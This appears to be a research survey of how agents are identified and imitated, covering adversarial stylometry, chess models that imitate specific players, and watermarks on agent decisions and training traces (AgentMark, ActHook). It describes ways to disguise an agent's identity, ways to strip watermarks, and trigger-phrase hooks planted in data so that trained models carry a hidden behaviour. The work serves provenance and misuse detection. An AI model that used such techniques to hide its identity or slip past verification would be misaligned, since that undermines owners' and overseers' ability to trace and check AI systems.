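Researchers have studied deliberate disguise mostly in writing. In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) collected at least 6,500 words of formal prose from each of their volunteers, none of whom were professional writers. Each volunteer then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style. In the other, they narrated their own day in the third person, trying to write like Cormac McCarthy after reading 2,500 words of his novel *The Road*.

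On undisguised writing, the classifiers named the right author more than 95% of the time. When writers hid their style, the classifiers did no better than guessing. When writers imitated McCarthy, the classifiers named him as the author up to 67% of the time, depending on the classifier. An earlier study, *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (Brennan and Greenstadt), reported that imitation succeeded 68% to 91% of the time, after each volunteer had worked for only 30 to 40 minutes.

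These experiments had no control group. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026) repeated the 2012 study with new volunteers and added a group who wrote a new essay without disguising their style. A standard classifier picked the author of each essay from ten candidates, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Essays | Writers | True author named |
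|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 21 | 37% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 17 | 22% |
| Hiding | 27 | 14% |

The classifier did badly even on undisguised essays, probably because their subject and genre differed from those of the reference samples. The same type of classifier had scored 82% with 40 candidates when the test and reference passages both came from the 2012 volunteers' old writing. Much of the fall in accuracy in the original study therefore came from the change of task, and the replication concludes that the original probably overstated the value of disguise. The groups are also small, so the gap between 14% and 22% could easily be due to chance.

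The 22% is the share of imitations that the classifier still traced to their real authors, so it measures how well the imitators hid, not how well they passed for McCarthy. According to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), two of the older classifiers attributed half of the imitations to him. But the volunteers' reference samples were school essays, work reports and similar documents, while McCarthy's were fiction, so a third-person story might have been attributed to him whoever wrote it. McCarthy's unusually distinctive style also makes him easier to imitate than a colleague.

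Writers can hide their habits more easily than most agents because they can say the same thing in many ways. Brennan and colleagues cite a study of the *Federalist Papers* in which 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to change a classifier's attribution from James Madison to Alexander Hamilton, although the researchers altered the classifier's input data, not the text. A chess player who changes 14 moves in 1,000 may lose games as a result. Changing her openings would probably disguise Ana with the least harm to her play, since several openings are about equally good. Random delays and a prescribed procedure disguised web-browsing agents only until the observer had examples of the disguised behaviour to train on.

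### Chess models that play like one person

Chess allows a more direct test of imitation, because researchers can give a model the positions a person faced and compare its moves with the person's. The usual measure is move matching, the share of positions in which the model's preferred move is the one the person played.

Weakening a chess engine does not make it play like a person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of networks trained to predict the moves of people at different ratings. Maia matched 46% to 52% of human moves, while conventional engines matched at most 46%. The latest general model, Maia-3, reaches 57.1% on a different set of games, according to *Chessformer* (2026).

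Personal models do somewhat better. The 400 networks in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* each matched their player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best general Maia model, but they needed at least 5,000 games per player to show a gain. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, cut the requirement to 20 games by starting from the settings of similar players whose games the network had already been trained on. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, built models of 16 leading past players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov.

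| Study | Players imitated | General model | Personal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Online players, 20 games each | 51.5% | 53.2% |
| Omi and colleagues | 47,864 online players | 54.4% | 59.0% |
| Sogliuzzo and colleagues | 16 leading players | 45.0% | 45.5% |

Identifying a player takes much less information than imitating one. Tang and colleagues' network picked a player out of 1,100 candidates with 89% accuracy from about 20 games, though it had trained on other games by those players. The same amount of play raised move-matching accuracy by less than two points. Tang and colleagues point out that choosing among known players is easier than predicting the next move.

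Move matching is also a poor measure of imitation. Ana plays the bishop move 60% of the time, so a model that always plays it matches her 60% of the time. A perfect copy, choosing at random with Ana's probabilities, would match her only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. An observer couldn't distinguish the perfect copy from Ana, but could detect the higher-scoring model because it never pushes the pawn. Ana has only a 0.6% chance of playing the bishop move ten times in a row.

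Sogliuzzo and colleagues found the same conflict between the two goals. When they added a short search to their personal models, move matching fell from 45.5% to 26.3%, but the overall pattern of moves became more like the player's. They measured this similarity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, after reducing each position and move to a point on a coarse two-dimensional map. The average divergence from the player's games was 0.159 for the general model, 0.141 for the personal models and 0.101 for the personal models with search.

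Games the researchers had kept aside were on average 0.046 from the same player's other games, and never more than 0.069. The 16 imitations with search were between 0.077 and 0.140 from their targets, so a verifier using a threshold of 0.07 would have accepted all the real players and rejected all the imitations. The closest two different players were 0.101 apart, so the average imitation was no closer to its target than one champion was to another with a similar style. Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that search may have improved the figure just by spreading the moves out more evenly. The models might also have come closer if they had chosen moves at random according to their probabilities, as in the example of Ana's perfect copy.

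Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, measured how much evidence each move gives about who played it, using eight elite grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna trained a general model on amateur and elite games by other players, then fitted a personal adjustment for each of the eight. On moves the models had not seen, each player's own model gave the actual moves a higher probability than any of the other seven did. The margins were only 0.007 nats per move over the general model and 0.004 over the average of the other players' models. At 0.004 nats per move, it takes about 1,600 moves, or 40 games, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1.

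These margins are minimum estimates of how much the players differ, because the models capture only part of each player's style. A second method, which adjusted the general model's top five moves, gave a margin of 0.020 nats between players. At that margin, about eight games would be enough instead of 40.

Hanna then had the models play each other and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same grandmasters, none of which the models had seen. The total variation distance between the real and simulated mixes of openings was 0.555 with the general model and 0.437 with the second kind of personal model. Even perfect imitation would give a distance of 0.319 because the samples of real games are small, so the personal models were closer than the general model but imperfect. Hanna also tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight players, and the correct assignment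 gave the closest match. These imitations would probably fool an observer choosing among eight names, but a verifier with enough games could reject them.

### Imitating a stronger agent

A weaker agent can copy a stronger one's habits, such as reading a file before editing it, but not choices it can't work out. If it could make all the same choices in the same situations, it would be equally strong.

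A gap in skill therefore sets a minimum on the accuracy an observer can achieve. Suppose a strong coding agent solves 80% of a set of tasks and a weaker imitator solves 50%. An observer who sees one task and guesses "strong" after a success and "weak" after a failure is right ½ (0.8 + 0.5) = 65% of the time, without looking at style. After 20 tasks, counting successes gives the right answer about 93% of the time. However, the observer must be able to check the work and know how often the genuine agent succeeds.

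The chess studies had ways to reduce this problem. Hanna's general model was trained partly on amateur games, so the study used the engine Stockfish to make poor moves less likely. Among the model's five most likely moves, a move rated one pawn worse than the best kept only about 14% of its relative weight. Omi and colleagues blended the style vectors of weaker and stronger players, and the blended players won more as the share of the stronger style grew. But the network that played the moves already had the skill to play in either style, and a weak human player does not gain that skill by adopting a grandmaster's openings.

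Training on a stronger agent's traces can teach real skill as well as habits. Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, trained small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,000 software-repair traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a reduced SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved rose from 0% to 13% for the version with 7 billion weights and from 1% to 24% for the version with 14 billion. Part of the smaller model's gain came from learning the required output format, which it had failed to produce before training. The larger model also went from 31 steps per task to 44.

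An agent can easily imitate a weaker one, but it then performs worse than it could. If it tries to pass for a stronger one, anyone who checks can see its failures. Imitation has defeated some identity tests for language-model services, according to Wang and colleagues, who developed LIDAR. They assume that an evader must also keep the service useful.

### Watermarks on an agent's choices

An owner who can't rely on an agent's natural habits to identify it can add a secret one. Kim, Fang and Sandholm tried this with chess engines in *Watermarking Game-Playing Agents in Perfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026), adapting a method that Kirchenbauer and others had developed for text.

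At each turn, the software uses a hash function to turn the current position into a number that looks random, then uses that number to split the legal moves into a "green" quarter and a "red" three-quarters. The engine scores the moves, adds half a centipawn (a hundredth of a pawn) to each green move and subtracts a sixth of a centipawn from each red one. It plays the move with the highest adjusted score. If a red move scores 30.0 centipawns and a green one 29.8, the adjusted scores are 29.8 and 30.3, so the engine plays the green move. If the red move is a whole pawn better, the engine still plays the red move.

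Someone with the key can repeat the split for each position and count the green moves. A player who knows nothing of the lists should choose a green move about a quarter of the time. For n moves, of which G are green,

z = (G − 0.25 n) / √(n × 0.25 × 0.75).

With 43 green moves out of 100, z is 18 / 4.33, or about 4.2. The researchers use a threshold of 4, which an honest player would pass by chance about three times in 100,000. The lists have nothing to do with chess, so an honest player's strength and style should not affect the count. Dailey's similarity test for engines lacked this advantage, so it needed a baseline from unrelated programs. A position that appears in several games always has the same green list, so a repeated opening should count only once.

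Kim and colleagues marked six engines, including Stockfish 17.1, and had each play 100 games against its unmarked version. The marked engines passed the threshold after one to nine games, and no unmarked engine passed it. The differences in playing strength were within the margin of error. A single game was weak evidence, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79. Raising the bonus to ten centipawns increased Stockfish's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.96 but lowered its rating by about 89 points.

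Occasional use of a marked engine is much harder to detect than constant use. Suppose the engine plays green moves 40% of the time, 15 percentage points more than chance. If a cheat uses it for every move, z reaches 4 after about 133 moves. If the cheat uses it for only one move in ten, the excess falls to 1.5 points, and z takes about 13,000 moves, or more than 300 games, to reach 4.

### Marks that leave the choices unchanged

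The chess method works by making the engine play slightly differently. If an agent already chooses at random, its owner can mark it more subtly. Suppose a coding agent would search the project with probability 0.6, read a file with probability 0.3 and run a test with probability 0.1. Software normally makes the choice with a random number between 0 and 1. The owner can replace that number with one computed from a secret key and the agent's history. To anyone without the key, the choices still look random and occur at the usual rates. Someone with the key can recompute each number and check whether it leads to the action the agent took.

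A marked agent always passes this check, while an unmarked one passes only by chance. A search therefore gives ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats of evidence, and a test run gives 2.30. The average is 0.90 nats per decision, so about eight such decisions give odds of 1,000 to 1. At 0.005 nats per decision, it would take 1,380. A decision with only one sensible option gives no evidence, because the key cannot affect the choice.

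*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling of this general kind for an agent's planning choices, such as which tool to use or which subgoal to pursue next. It asks the agent to state its probabilities, so the method works with models that customers can reach only through a provider's interface. The mark can carry an identifying code as well as a yes-or-no signal. An earlier scheme, *Agent Guide* (2025), instead biases high-level choices, such as whether an agent on a social network bookmarks or likes a post, and leaves the details to the agent.

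Missing records interfere with watermarks that depend on the agent's history. If a log is missing one step, a verifier who numbers the steps from the beginning will use the wrong key value for every later step. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this by checking short runs of neighbouring actions separately, so a gap affects only the runs that include it. Its detector also compares the real key's score with the scores of many random keys to show how high an unmarked trace can score by chance, without assuming that the agent's actions are independent.

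### Marks that pass into a trained model

Meng and colleagues developed ActHook, a method for marking traces so that their owner can tell whether someone has trained a model on them. ActHook inserts an extra harmless action, called a hook, into 5% of the traces and adds a secret phrase to the user's request in those traces. In software repair, for example, the hook may be a command that lists a folder's contents just after the agent creates a file. A model trained on the traces learns to perform the hook more often when the phrase appears.

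To test a suspect model, the owner gives it tasks with and without the phrase and compares how often it performs the hook. The habit alone is weak evidence, because many models list a folder after creating a file. An increase caused by the phrase is stronger evidence, because an unrelated model should not respond to the phrase, even if it learned from the same public code. The owner also repeats the tasks with a meaningless phrase that was never in the data, and tests whether the real phrase has a larger effect. If the phrase raises the hook's rate from 10% to 50%, about 15 runs are enough to detect 95% of the models trained on the data while wrongly flagging 1% of other models.

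ActHook's average AUROC was 0.943 for the Qwen model with 7 billion weights across mathematics, web search and software repair. Each test used a single task, run eight times, so an owner can get stronger evidence by using more tasks. The marks had little effect on the model's work. On software repair, the marked model solved 12.3% or 12.7% of the tasks, depending on the type of mark, and the unmarked model solved 13.0%. Smaller models learned the marks less well. With 3 billion weights, the AUROC for software repair was between 0.52 and 0.59, little better than guessing.

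The researchers also had another language model rewrite the traces, with instructions to remove any watermark. AUROC stayed at or above 0.83 for five of the six combinations of task and mark. The exception was the file-listing mark in software repair, whose AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.56. Rewriting could also harm the data. In one case, the model's success rate in mathematics fell from 75% to 52%.

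ActHook suits an owner who publishes a dataset, because the owner controls both the requests and the answers in it. A company that suspects customers of distilling its model controls only the answers, so it would need a mark that doesn't rely on a phrase in the customer's request. Kim and colleagues, citing work on text, expect a student to inherit their chess watermark from a marked teacher, but they tested only the marked engines.

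All of these marks depend on the owner's cooperation. Stockfish's code is public, so a cheat can run a copy without a watermark. A reseller who swaps in a cheaper model has no reason to mark it, and a customer can't add a mark to someone else's service. Even if the owner cooperates, the key has to stay secret, because anyone who obtains it can mark another agent's choices and make that agent look like the owner's.
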